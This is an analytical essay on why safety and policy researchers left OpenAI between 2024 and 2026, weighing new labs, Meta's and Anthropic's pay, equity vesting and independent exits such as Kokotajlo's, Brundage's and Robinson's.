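Thinking Machines Lab took more people from OpenAI, but very few of them had worked on safety. Goldman reported that when Murati resigned in September 2024, she said she wanted "to do my own exploration". By October, the press was reporting that she was in talks to raise more than $100 million.

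She too had complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) describes her recorded testimony for the Musk trial, in which she said that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her. But her concerns went back at least to 2023, when she supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and she stayed for ten months after Altman's return. Something besides her complaints must explain why she left when she did. The prospect of her own company is an obvious candidate, but she may also have left because those ten months wore her down.

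The early hires Goldman named were Jonathan Lachman, OpenAI's former head of special projects, Christian Gibson from its supercomputing team, and Mario Saltarelli, an IT manager. The founding team also included the former OpenAI researchers Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. With Murati, Schulman and Lilian Weng, that makes nine people who had worked at OpenAI. Only Schulman and Weng had led safety work there, and Schulman had moved to Anthropic before joining the new lab.

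Murati's company seems to have attracted people who wanted to build something new with colleagues they already knew, and most such people at OpenAI worked outside the safety teams. The company did not present itself as a refuge for safety researchers. Its first product, released in October 2025, was Tinker, a tool that helps developers adapt an existing language model to a particular task. This pattern would be strange if new labs appealed to people mainly as places to do safety work properly.

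Schulman's choice fits that description. When he joined in February 2025, the company had not announced a name or a clear product direction, so he could not have been comparing its safety record with Anthropic's. He had chosen Anthropic six months earlier for its alignment work, but he left it for a start-up run by a former colleague. He may also have found the new job more satisfying. In September 2026, Patel interviewed him in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), along with other researchers at what Patel called "openish companies". The label suits Thinking Machines, which had by then released a model that outsiders can download and run. If Schulman was still there, he had stayed for about 19 months, compared with five at Anthropic. His move doesn't count among the safety staff new labs took from OpenAI, because he had already left OpenAI.

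### How long the founding teams stayed

Investors put about $2 billion into Thinking Machines in July 2025, at a valuation of roughly $12 billion, but some of its founders still left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta late that year. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI, and said the company had been preparing to hire them for several weeks. The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. According to Simo, he told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and she fired him on the Wednesday. Murati cited his conduct, and Simo told staff that OpenAI did not share her concerns.

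An unnamed former OpenAI researcher, relying on contact with Thinking Machines employees, told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages" to those who returned. The article gives no figures for the offers. The same source mentioned frustration over the lab's unclear product plans, though the lab had apparently resolved this recently, and suspected Simo of trying to spoil Murati's fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs struggle to get enough chips, and that the three would work under Simo, who ran products, rather than under OpenAI's head of research. This may mean that they wanted to build things people would use.

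Any of these explanations would count against the idea that control over research outweighs whatever an established lab can offer. Zoph and Metz had as much control as almost anyone in the field, and they gave it up within a year of the launch. They may have valued it less than they expected to, or found that it was of little use without enough chips.

Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) gives several reasons why AI founders leave their companies so readily. Many are primarily researchers, with little attachment to running a business. The labs build such similar products that it is hard to tell competitors from collaborators. Starting a company is also comparatively easy, so founders have not put in the years of hard work that might make them want to stay, and investors increasingly let them sell some of their shares early. The same conditions would make it easy to leave OpenAI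 for a start-up. A researcher who treats founding a lab as an experiment, and who can get a well-paid job if it fails, needs only a mild preference to try it.

Thinking Machines began with a founding team of 42. By May 2026, 13 of them had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. More than two-thirds of the team had stayed while Meta and OpenAI offered very large pay packages. The senior people were the most likely to leave, presumably because they received the best offers.

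SSI also lost a founder when Gross, its chief executive, went to Meta in June 2025. He had never been on OpenAI's safety staff, so his exit is little help in explaining why anyone left OpenAI. The two founders who had come from OpenAI stayed, Sutskever as the new chief executive and Levy as president. Globes reported that SSI turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company.

| Left a new lab's founding team | When | Next employer | Earlier safety post at OpenAI |
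|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Gross (SSI) | June 2025 | Meta | No |
| Andrew Tulloch (Thinking Machines) | Late 2025 | Meta | No |
| Barret Zoph (Thinking Machines) | January 2026 | OpenAI | No |
| Luke Metz (Thinking Machines) | January 2026 | OpenAI | No |
| Sam Schoenholz (Thinking Machines) | January 2026 | OpenAI | No |
| Lilian Weng (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | OpenAI | Yes |

### Lilian Weng

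Weng had been OpenAI's vice president for safety research and head of its safety systems group, which builds protections into the models the public uses. She left in November 2024, two months after Murati, and became a co-founder of Thinking Machines when it launched the following February. Murati was already seeking funding in October, so she could easily have asked Weng to join before Weng resigned, but nobody has published evidence that she did.

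In late July 2026 Weng announced that she was stepping down because of her health. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her further than her body could bear. She had tried to rest but felt guilty doing so while the lab hurried to finish Inkling, its first openly downloadable model. She considered a narrower role at the company but decided it would not suit her. She said she wanted something "more predictable" and "scoped".

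The next day OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026) that she would lead a senior team working on speeding up the company's own research, and in particular on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. As an employee she could leave payroll, fundraising and worries about the company's survival to others, even if the research was just as hard, though The Next Web remarked that the new job did not sound calmer. It may have taken both her illness and OpenAI's offer to make her leave. Companies rarely agree a senior appointment overnight, so the two sides had almost certainly talked before her announcement.

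Weng's return also suggests that she didn't leave OpenAI in 2024 over safety. If she had thought the company reckless, it would be odd for her to come back to a job speeding up its AI research. She may have changed her mind in 20 months, or decided that she could make such work safer from the inside, but it is more likely that she had never found OpenAI's approach to safety intolerable and that Murati's project had attracted her in its own right. That makes Weng a better example than Sutskever of a safety leader whom a new lab drew away. But she had that chance only because Murati had left OpenAI first, and Murati had grievances of her own.

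## The case that money drew people, and the pay contest of 2025

Money can draw people away from a company that has treated them well. A safety researcher at OpenAI might respect her managers, like her team and think the company reasonably careful, but still leave if someone offered her so much that she would never need a salary again. Giving her more chips for her experiments would not keep her. This view has some support from the finding that job satisfaction matters less when people leave because of unsolicited offers.

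Money can attract people who care about safety, and their concern may even make it more appealing. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An OpenAI employee with similar ideals could reasonably decide that giving $50 million to safety research would do more good than spending another few years doing it herself. Researchers also have a reason to take large offers quickly, since some worry, according to Axios, that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI.

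If money mattered most, OpenAI should have found it especially hard to keep its safety staff in the summer of 2025, when Meta began bidding for OpenAI's researchers.

### What Meta offered

Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting for a new superintelligence group. Bloomberg's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (17 June 2025) reported Altman's claim, made on his brother's podcast Uncapped, that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He called the offers crazy and said that so far "none of our best people" had accepted.

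People at Meta disputed the figure almost immediately. Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, called it "fake news", according to Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million*. When someone on X suggested that Altman had named such a high figure to make anyone Meta approached feel underpaid, Beyer agreed and called it a brilliant move. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff at a leaked meeting that Altman was "being dishonest", according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler also quotes him as saying "the market's hot. It's not that hot." Bosworth added that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles at a premium, and that the $100 million was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different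 things".

Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman wanted his staff to find Meta's real offers disappointing. Bosworth was talking to Meta employees, whose median pay the year before had been $417,400, and who must have wondered why newcomers deserved so much more. But the two accounts differ less than the word "dishonest" suggests. Bosworth accepted that a few people were getting enormous packages, but denied that Meta was offering them widely or as a single payment on arrival.

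*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang $200 million over several years. Pang had run Apple's work on large AI models and never worked at OpenAI, but his pay is one of the better-documented sums. If he could get that much, a few OpenAI researchers probably received offers of around $100 million over several years. Altman's claim that "a lot of people" did is harder to believe. Even $10 million would have been life-changing for most of these researchers, since Fortune (2025) put the pay of Meta's own research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year.

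### Whom Meta hired from OpenAI

Altman's claim that none of his best people had gone soon stopped being true. Beyer and his Zurich colleagues announced their move on 26 June. Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers the next day, and on 30 June Zuckerberg named seven in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. In mid-July Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025) added two names that WIRED had reported. That makes twelve people. The descriptions below of their work at OpenAI come mostly from Zuckerberg's memo.

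| Recruit | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer | Computer vision; co-founded the Zurich office |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | Computer vision; co-founded the Zurich office |
| Xiaohua Zhai | Computer vision; co-founded the Zurich office |
| Trapit Bansal | Training models to reason step by step |
| Shuchao Bi | Voice mode; led post-training for models that handle sound and images |
| Huiwen Chang | Image generation |
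| Ji Lin | Reasoning models and Operator, an agent that uses a computer |
| Hongyu Ren | Small reasoning models; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | Reasoning models; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT and GPT-4; led work on synthetic training data |
| Jason Wei | The first reasoning model, o1, and the deep research tool |
| Hyung Won Chung | Joined from Google in 2023; Reuters names no project |

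None of the twelve appears to have been on the safety staff. The memo focused on products that would impress Meta's employees, and it may have left out some safety-related work. Bi and Ren led post-training for some of OpenAI's models, and developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, but nothing suggests that safety was either man's main job. Fortune (2025) reported in late July that more than a dozen OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months, so the list is slightly incomplete.

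This does not show that safety researchers are harder to tempt with money. If one in twenty of OpenAI's researchers worked on safety, a figure chosen only for illustration, twelve researchers picked at random would include no safety staff slightly more than half the time (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). Meta was also not picking at random. It needed better models, and Zuckerberg did not mention safety in his memo. OpenAI's alignment researchers may have turned Meta down, but more likely few of them received offers.

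The list does show that the contest cannot explain many of OpenAI's safety departures. Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage and Weng had all left by November 2024, at least half a year before Meta's offers became news.

Money could still have influenced the earlier departures. When Leike changed jobs, experienced researchers could reportedly already get packages of up to $10 million. The timing doesn't rule out money in later departures such as Vallone's, either. She gave notice in October 2025, when every lab knew what Meta had been paying. Nobody has published what Anthropic offered her, or what OpenAI might have paid to keep her.

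### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

On 28 June, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’* reported that OpenAI had lost eight people to Meta in two weeks. Chen wrote that he and Altman were talking "around the clock" to employees who had offers, and that the company was "recalibrating comp", meaning pay, and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. He insisted that there were limits to what OpenAI would do, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*. Bosworth told Meta staff that Altman was making counter-offers.

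Much of OpenAI's pay is in shares. Particle.news' *OpenAI Scraps Vesting Cliff for New Hires to Retain AI Talent*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, puts the projected cost of stock pay in 2025 at about $6 billion.

OpenAI also let new employees own their shares sooner. Start-ups usually have a one-year "vesting cliff", meaning that employees own none of their shares until they have worked there for a year, when they receive the first quarter at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025, before Meta's offers became public, and abolished it that December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Musk's company xAI had made a similar change in the summer. Simo told staff that the new rule would encourage newcomers to take risks, because they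 would no longer fear losing their job before they owned any shares.

Removing the vesting cliff helps OpenAI hire people more than it helps keep them. A researcher who has been there for three years has already passed her cliff and gains nothing from its removal. A new recruit who leaves after four months now keeps some shares, which he would have forfeited under the old rules, so he has less financial reason to stay.

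Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that he had posted a message to the whole company saying he would not bid against Meta's offers to individual employees. Anthropic gives each candidate a non-negotiable level when they join, and he would not abandon that system. He said an employee does not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name". He thought Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that such commitment could not be bought.

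Amodei said that many of his staff had refused Meta's offers, some without even speaking to Zuckerberg. Others left despite the policy. Joel Pobar, who worked on running Anthropic's models efficiently, was on Zuckerberg's list, and *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the engineer Anton Bakhtin also left for Meta.

A company that refuses to negotiate levels is unlikely to have won OpenAI's safety staff in individual bidding wars. But Amodei was speaking in July 2025, more than a year after Leike arrived, and he did not say how Anthropic assigns levels to famous recruits. Anthropic could also have attracted people with money without making special offers, if its standard package for senior researchers was better than OpenAI's.

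### What a safety job paid

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised one of its most senior safety jobs, head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). The new head would work to reduce harms from OpenAI's models in areas such as cybersecurity and users' mental health. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". The previous head, Aleksander Madry, had moved to a job on AI reasoning in 2024.

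The $555,000 salary is close to the top of the range that Fortune gave for Meta's research scientists, so OpenAI was not paying its safety leaders badly by industry standards, though it was paying them very little compared with the offers in the bidding war. At that salary, earning $100 million would take about 180 years. OpenAI did not say how much equity came with the post, and because the company's value was rising so quickly, the equity could have been worth far more than the salary. The pay for one executive job is also weak evidence of what ordinary alignment researchers earned.

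### What it costs to leave

Comparing salaries leaves out most of what a researcher gains or loses by moving. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Nadia does safety research at OpenAI. She has $2 million of unvested shares, which will become hers over the next two years if she stays. If she resigns today, she loses them. She keeps her vested shares wherever she works, so they do not affect the comparison between staying and leaving. A rival offers her the same salary and a new grant of shares, of which $2 million would vest in the same two years. It can also add a signing grant of a further $1 million in shares that would vest in that time.

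Stock-market listings complicate the choice. Suppose either company's shares would triple in value if it listed within two years, and would otherwise stay at today's price. If a company has a 50% chance of listing, its shares are worth on average twice today's price. With a 20% chance, they are worth 1.4 times today's price.

| Nadia's situation | Shares if she stays | Shares if she moves | Gain from moving |
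|---|---|---|---|
| No signing grant, no prospect of a listing | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | None |
| Signing grant, no prospect of a listing | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Signing grant; rival has a 50% chance of listing, OpenAI 20% | $2.8 million | $6.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Signing grant; rival already listed, OpenAI has a 50% chance | $4.0 million | $3.0 million | Loss of $1.0 million |

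Even the offer without a signing grant could change what Nadia does, although it makes her no richer. If she left for a university that matched her salary but gave her no shares, she would lose $2 million. Suppose she is unhappy enough at OpenAI to give up $1 million to leave, but no more. She stays if the university is her only alternative, but leaves if a rival replaces the shares she would forfeit. Her departure counts as pulled, like Ben's in the earlier example, and money made it possible, although she could truthfully tell friends that she had not left for the money.

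The chance of a listing changes the result more than the signing grant does. In the third case, OpenAI would have to give her new shares worth about $2.3 million at today's price to match the rival. In the last case, it can keep her without giving her anything, because by leaving she would give up shares that may be about to triple in value. The averages overstate how attractive each gamble would be to most people, who prefer a certain $1 million to an even chance of $2 million. They also leave out tax and the risk that the rival dismisses her before her new shares vest.

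### The lure of a company about to list

By 2026 both companies had a real prospect of going public. OpenAI said in June that it had confidentially filed to do so, though Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had not decided when to go ahead. Anthropic listed first, in November, at $83 a share.

Anthropic's IPO price made many of its staff extremely rich. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the offer price by the 2.8 billion shares covered by employees' options and stock awards. That comes to an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before subtracting what they must pay to turn options into shares. A typical employee has less, because the earliest hires hold so much more. Fore reports that at least 400 of them would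 be worth $100 million or more. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, people who joined as late as 2023 have shares worth nine figures.

Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers, but it ended up giving many of its early staff as much as the sums Altman had called crazy, through ordinary grants of shares in a company whose value then soared. In August 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) put Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion. The offer price implied a value of about $1.1 trillion, roughly eighteen times as much, though each share gained less because the company had issued new ones in between.

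Those fortunes are poor evidence of why anyone joined in 2024, because nobody could have counted on them when Anthropic was promising but had a real chance of failing. It is also hard to explain why Schulman left after five months if he had joined for the shares. If he had the standard one-year cliff, he kept none of them. His terms are not public, and he presumably got founding shares in Thinking Machines instead, but someone who had moved for Anthropic's equity would have had good reason to stay until some of it vested.

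The argument from money is much stronger for people who moved in late 2025 or 2026, when they could see the listing coming. Axios reported in August 2026 that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company listed. It also cited a source familiar with the matter who said Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. That account is second-hand and covers new staff in general, not safety researchers from OpenAI. But a year earlier, Amodei had argued that commitment to the mission protected Anthropic from Meta's pay offers. If he now doubted that all his recruits shared that commitment, Anthropic's success had weakened the best argument that its hires came for the work.

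Since November the advantage may have shifted to OpenAI. People who join Anthropic now receive shares at a price the stock market has already set. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed that Friday at $88.30. OpenAI can still offer its staff the hope that their shares will jump when the company lists, so their position is something like Nadia's last case.

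### How pay keeps people at OpenAI

OpenAI's pay was keeping people there long before Meta started bidding for staff. Goldman (2024) reported in December that about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each. The company's valuation had doubled in a year to $157 billion, and by the time it filed for a listing it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anyone who left in autumn 2024 gave up most of that growth on any unvested shares. Money was therefore a reason to stay for a safety researcher without a matching offer, and people who quit without joining a rival gave up equity to do so.

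If OpenAI's shares were valuable enough to keep some discontented employees from leaving, the safety staff who left were only some of those who wanted to. The number of departures then understates how much was wrong at OpenAI, and would have understated it more each time the share price rose. A rival that compensated employees for the shares they gave up would have let some of them leave. They would have needed the rival's money to leave when they did, but it would mostly have offset the value of their OpenAI shares.

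Paying people well can also make it easier for them to leave. An employee who had sold $5 million of shares to SoftBank could afford to work for a non-profit, or not work for a while, without a rival's help. Anthropic may soon see the same effect, a possibility that Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised on the day the company listed. Anthropic is lifting its restrictions on insiders' share sales in stages over the year after the listing, but insiders can still resign and keep the shares they already own.

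Researchers who could choose freely did not always take the highest offer. None of the best-known safety leavers went to Meta. Leike and Vallone joined Anthropic, which says it doesn't negotiate pay, and in early 2025 Schulman and Weng joined a start-up that had not yet released a product. Money is a more plausible explanation for some moves by people outside the safety teams, including the Thinking Machines founders who reportedly returned to OpenAI for very large packages. The safety staff who left in 2024 had other reasons to go, and money more likely helped determine whether they could afford to.

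## The case that people were leaving anyway, and the exits to no new employer

Between February 2024 and October 2026, at least eight well-known members of OpenAI's safety and policy staff resigned without announcing a job at a rival lab, and none is publicly known to have taken one since. A rival is unlikely to have recruited people who never went to work for it, so they probably did not leave because of colleagues at Anthropic, a founder's shares or an offer from Meta.

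The eight also left on worse terms than those who changed labs. They gave up their salaries and any unvested shares, and as far as anyone knows, no new employer made up the difference. If people would leave on those terms, colleagues with the same complaints and a good offer seem unlikely to have stayed. On this view, Anthropic only changed where some people went after OpenAI, because they would have left anyway.

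| Leaver | Work at OpenAI | Departure | Plan at the time | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Interpretability, on the Superalignment team | February 2024 | None announced | Spoke publicly about AI risk |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | None announced | Founded a forecasting non-profit |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Start or join a non-profit | Founded a non-profit that promotes audits of AI labs |
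| Richard Ngo | Forecasting and governance research | November 2024 | Independent research | Independent research |
| Steven Adler | Safety research and launch programmes | November 2024 | A break | Independent writing on AI safety |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy research on advanced AI | November 2024 | Undecided | Joined a non-profit that studies AI welfare |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | July 2026 | Work on safe AI outside a major lab | Not yet known |
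| David Robinson | Transparency and safety reports | October 2026 | None announced | Essay and interviews |

### Leavers who had lost trust in OpenAI

Kokotajlo's resignation is among the clearest cases of someone leaving out of dissatisfaction with OpenAI. He had given up a philosophy doctorate to work at two research non-profits before he joined the company in 2022. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes him as a former governance researcher, someone who studies how companies and governments should manage powerful AI. In his profile on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo writes that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He told a reporter that he had joined with substantial hope and gradually lost trust in the company's leaders.

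His departure combines two of Lee and Mitchell's paths out of a job, neither of which involves a recruiter. The employer offended his values, and he left with no new job in view, but his discontent had built up slowly rather than following a single shocking event.

Saunders gave a similar reason, telling a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Marcus's list in May 2024 grouped Saunders and Kokotajlo with Leike and Sutskever, but Saunders had resigned in February and Kokotajlo in April. The Superalignment team still existed when they left, and Leike was still at OpenAI, so he could not have been drawing them to Anthropic.

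Saunders is also the closest comparison to Leike. Both worked on the Superalignment team, left in the first half of 2024, and had lost patience with how OpenAI's leaders were handling safety. Saunders left without a job at a rival lab, which makes it more likely that Leike would have left without one too. But Leike had more to lose, because he was leading a research programme that he could continue only at a company with very large models.

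Robinson left more than two years later. He had led transparency work on the safety team (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), and *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) credits him with the safety reports for a dozen launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. He said that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). A week later he told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). In response to the essay, OpenAI said it was tightening security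 in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

Robinson objected to the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails, as well as to the pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this practice is bound to produce failures from time to time, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster, but he thought AI companies in general did not know how to do this. His complaint therefore applied to OpenAI's rivals too and gave him little reason to look for a job at one.

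Ngo left to do independent research, but he is hard to group with people who simply wanted more freedom. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant factor in his leaving, while bad safety policies had not. If so, stricter rules on testing would not have kept him at OpenAI, though different leaders might have.

### What Kokotajlo was prepared to lose

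In spring 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that Time puts at about $2 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that later interviewed him, says he risked millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was unsure how to value the shares, but that they were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Based on Time's figure of $2 million, the rest of their net worth was about $350,000 at most ($2 million ÷ 0.85 ≈ $2.35 million in total). He added that the family was doing fine and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

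OpenAI soon said it would not take away people's shares for refusing to sign. But Kokotajlo had already refused, and he was writing about the shares as something he had given up. His belief when he refused is a better guide to his motives than OpenAI's later statement.

None of the other seven seems to have published a comparable figure, so this is the clearest public figure for what it cost to leave OpenAI with the right to criticise the company. Kokotajlo could have resigned, signed the agreement and kept his vested shares, losing only his salary and unvested shares.

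The $2 million is still good evidence against recruitment in Kokotajlo's case. A contented employee who leaves for a better job has little need to criticise his old employer, and would be unlikely to give up $2 million for the freedom to do so. A rival would also have had to offer him that much just to make up for not signing. But we can't infer from this what his colleagues would have given up. He may have cared more about speaking freely than almost anyone else at the company, and most people who left in those years were not willing to take the same risk publicly.

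### Independence as a pull of its own

Brundage criticized OpenAI little when he left. He announced his departure on 23 October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and left two days later, after more than six years at the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called advising its executives and board on AGI readiness "essentially my dream job" and recommended OpenAI to most people as a place to work, particularly on safety and security. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but thought that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree.

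He gave three reasons for going, and said he could not tell which mattered most:

- He had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI was now so prominent, and its publications so closely reviewed, that he could not publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but they had "become too much" for him.
- He wanted to be less biased. People who work closely with colleagues every day find it hard to judge their employer impartially, and outsiders are right to doubt policy advice from someone with a financial interest in it.
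- He had finished much of what he came to do. He had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to change, and he expected to have more effect on the rest of the world from outside.

Brundage's first reason can count as push or pull, since one can say either that OpenAI's publication rules pushed him out or that the freedom to publish drew him away. It is more useful to ask what OpenAI could have changed. Giving him more time and reviewing his papers less strictly would have dealt with most of the first reason, but OpenAI could not have made him independent of the company while he worked there. To that extent he resembles a researcher who leaves to found a lab, because he wanted something that no employer could give an employee.

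This kind of independence also rules out working for a rival lab. A policy expert at Anthropic has shares in an AI company and colleagues he likes, so readers would have as much reason to discount his advice on regulation as an OpenAI employee's. Brundage wrote that he wanted to influence AI "from outside the industry rather than inside", so no lab could have hired him away on those terms, whatever it paid.

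He also does not seem to have had an offer from a non-profit. He planned to start one, join one, or do both, and expected to work out the details with possible co-founders over the following months. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI labs. His departure does not count as pulled, because that requires an outside offer, although the prospect of independence did draw him.

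Campbell had meant to continue the kind of work that Brundage was leaving behind. In a message to colleagues after almost three and a half years at OpenAI, she was grateful that the company had supported research on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences). But Brundage had gone and OpenAI had broken up the AGI Readiness team, and she could no longer see a place for herself to do such work. She thought she could pursue safe AGI more effectively outside the company. Brundage had made a similar case for independence, but he chose to leave while he still had the job he wanted, whereas Campbell left after losing the team that made her job possible. If the team had survived, she might well have stayed.

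Adler complained less about OpenAI than about the race among AI labs. He had led safety research and programmes for product launches, and he left in mid-November 2024 and announced his departure in late January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as being "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He said that even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would have to worry about others cutting corners to catch up, and that this pushed all of them to go faster. On that reasoning, rivals helped cause his departure by competing with OpenAI, not by recruiting him, and a job at one of them would have put him back in the same race.

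Achiam said the least about why he was leaving. He led the Mission Alignment team, which had taken over some of Brundage's projects in October 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. About five months after the breakup, Achiam said he was leaving, after nearly nine years at the company. He told staff that no single incident had led to his decision and that he would keep working on safe AI from outside a major lab, according to the summary of a WIRED report in AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). That statement is consistent with the loss of his team having made him want to leave, as it did Campbell, but he may also have accepted the post of chief futurist as an agreeable way to spend his last months, and the statement is equally consistent with that.

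Of the eight, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Robinson left mainly because they no longer trusted OpenAI to be careful enough, and Ngo left partly because he did not trust its leaders. Brundage mainly wanted independence, Campbell had lost the place where she did her work, and Adler objected to the race as a whole. People outside OpenAI can't say much about Achiam. So it would be wrong to list all eight departures as protests. But a departure is evidence against recruitment if the person left without a rival's help, whether or not it was a protest, so Brundage's counts as much as Kokotajlo's.

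### Whether a non-profit or an audience can recruit people too

Someone who thinks pull mattered could answer that jobs outside rival labs can also attract people. Non-profits that study AI risk offer like-minded colleagues, a mission and some pay. Kokotajlo had worked at two before he joined OpenAI, so he knew what the work was like and probably whom to ask for funding. Within about a year of leaving OpenAI, he was running his own non-profit, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read story about how AI might take over by 2030.

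This argument has some merit, particularly for Brundage and Campbell. Policy researchers would have been less likely to leave OpenAI if they could not have done policy research elsewhere. But even if non-profits drew these people out, OpenAI's rivals did not, and an agreement among AI labs not to hire each other's staff would have kept none of them.

The prospect of a public audience can also tempt people to leave. Editors are much more interested in a critic who has just resigned from OpenAI than in one who never worked there. Robinson published an essay in a national magazine when he resigned, then spoke to NPR and the journalist Ezra Klein. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) discussed the Klein interview. 80,000 Hours reports that about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. An ambitious safety researcher who writes well might decide that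 she would have more influence as a former employee than as a current one.

The evidence suggests that Kokotajlo did not leave to get attention. Soon after he resigned, he wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI and that the thought of media attention scared him a little. He did want to keep the option of speaking, but that isn't the same as wanting to be famous. Robinson evidently did want to be heard, since he must have written his essay before or very soon after he left. But the essay was about what he thought OpenAI was doing wrong, so a platform appealed to him only because he already had complaints about the company.

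### Whether they could afford to go, and whether they knew a job was waiting

OpenAI equity made it easier to resign without another job. Brundage had been at the company for six years and Achiam for almost nine, so both probably had a great deal of vested equity.

Money from OpenAI explains why some people could leave without help from a rival, but it doesn't show that they needed any. If the money freed discontented people to leave, their discontent was still the reason they left. Wealth also doesn't explain Kokotajlo's departure, since he thought he was giving up most of his wealth by leaving.

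The objection does limit how far one can generalise from these cases, because people with the same grievances can differ in whether they can afford to quit. Suppose ten people on a safety team are equally unhappy. Five have savings and quit with nothing lined up. The other five have mortgages and stay until Anthropic offers them jobs. An observer who saw the first five leave might conclude that the other five would have left anyway, but without the offers they would have stayed, at least while they had mortgages to pay.

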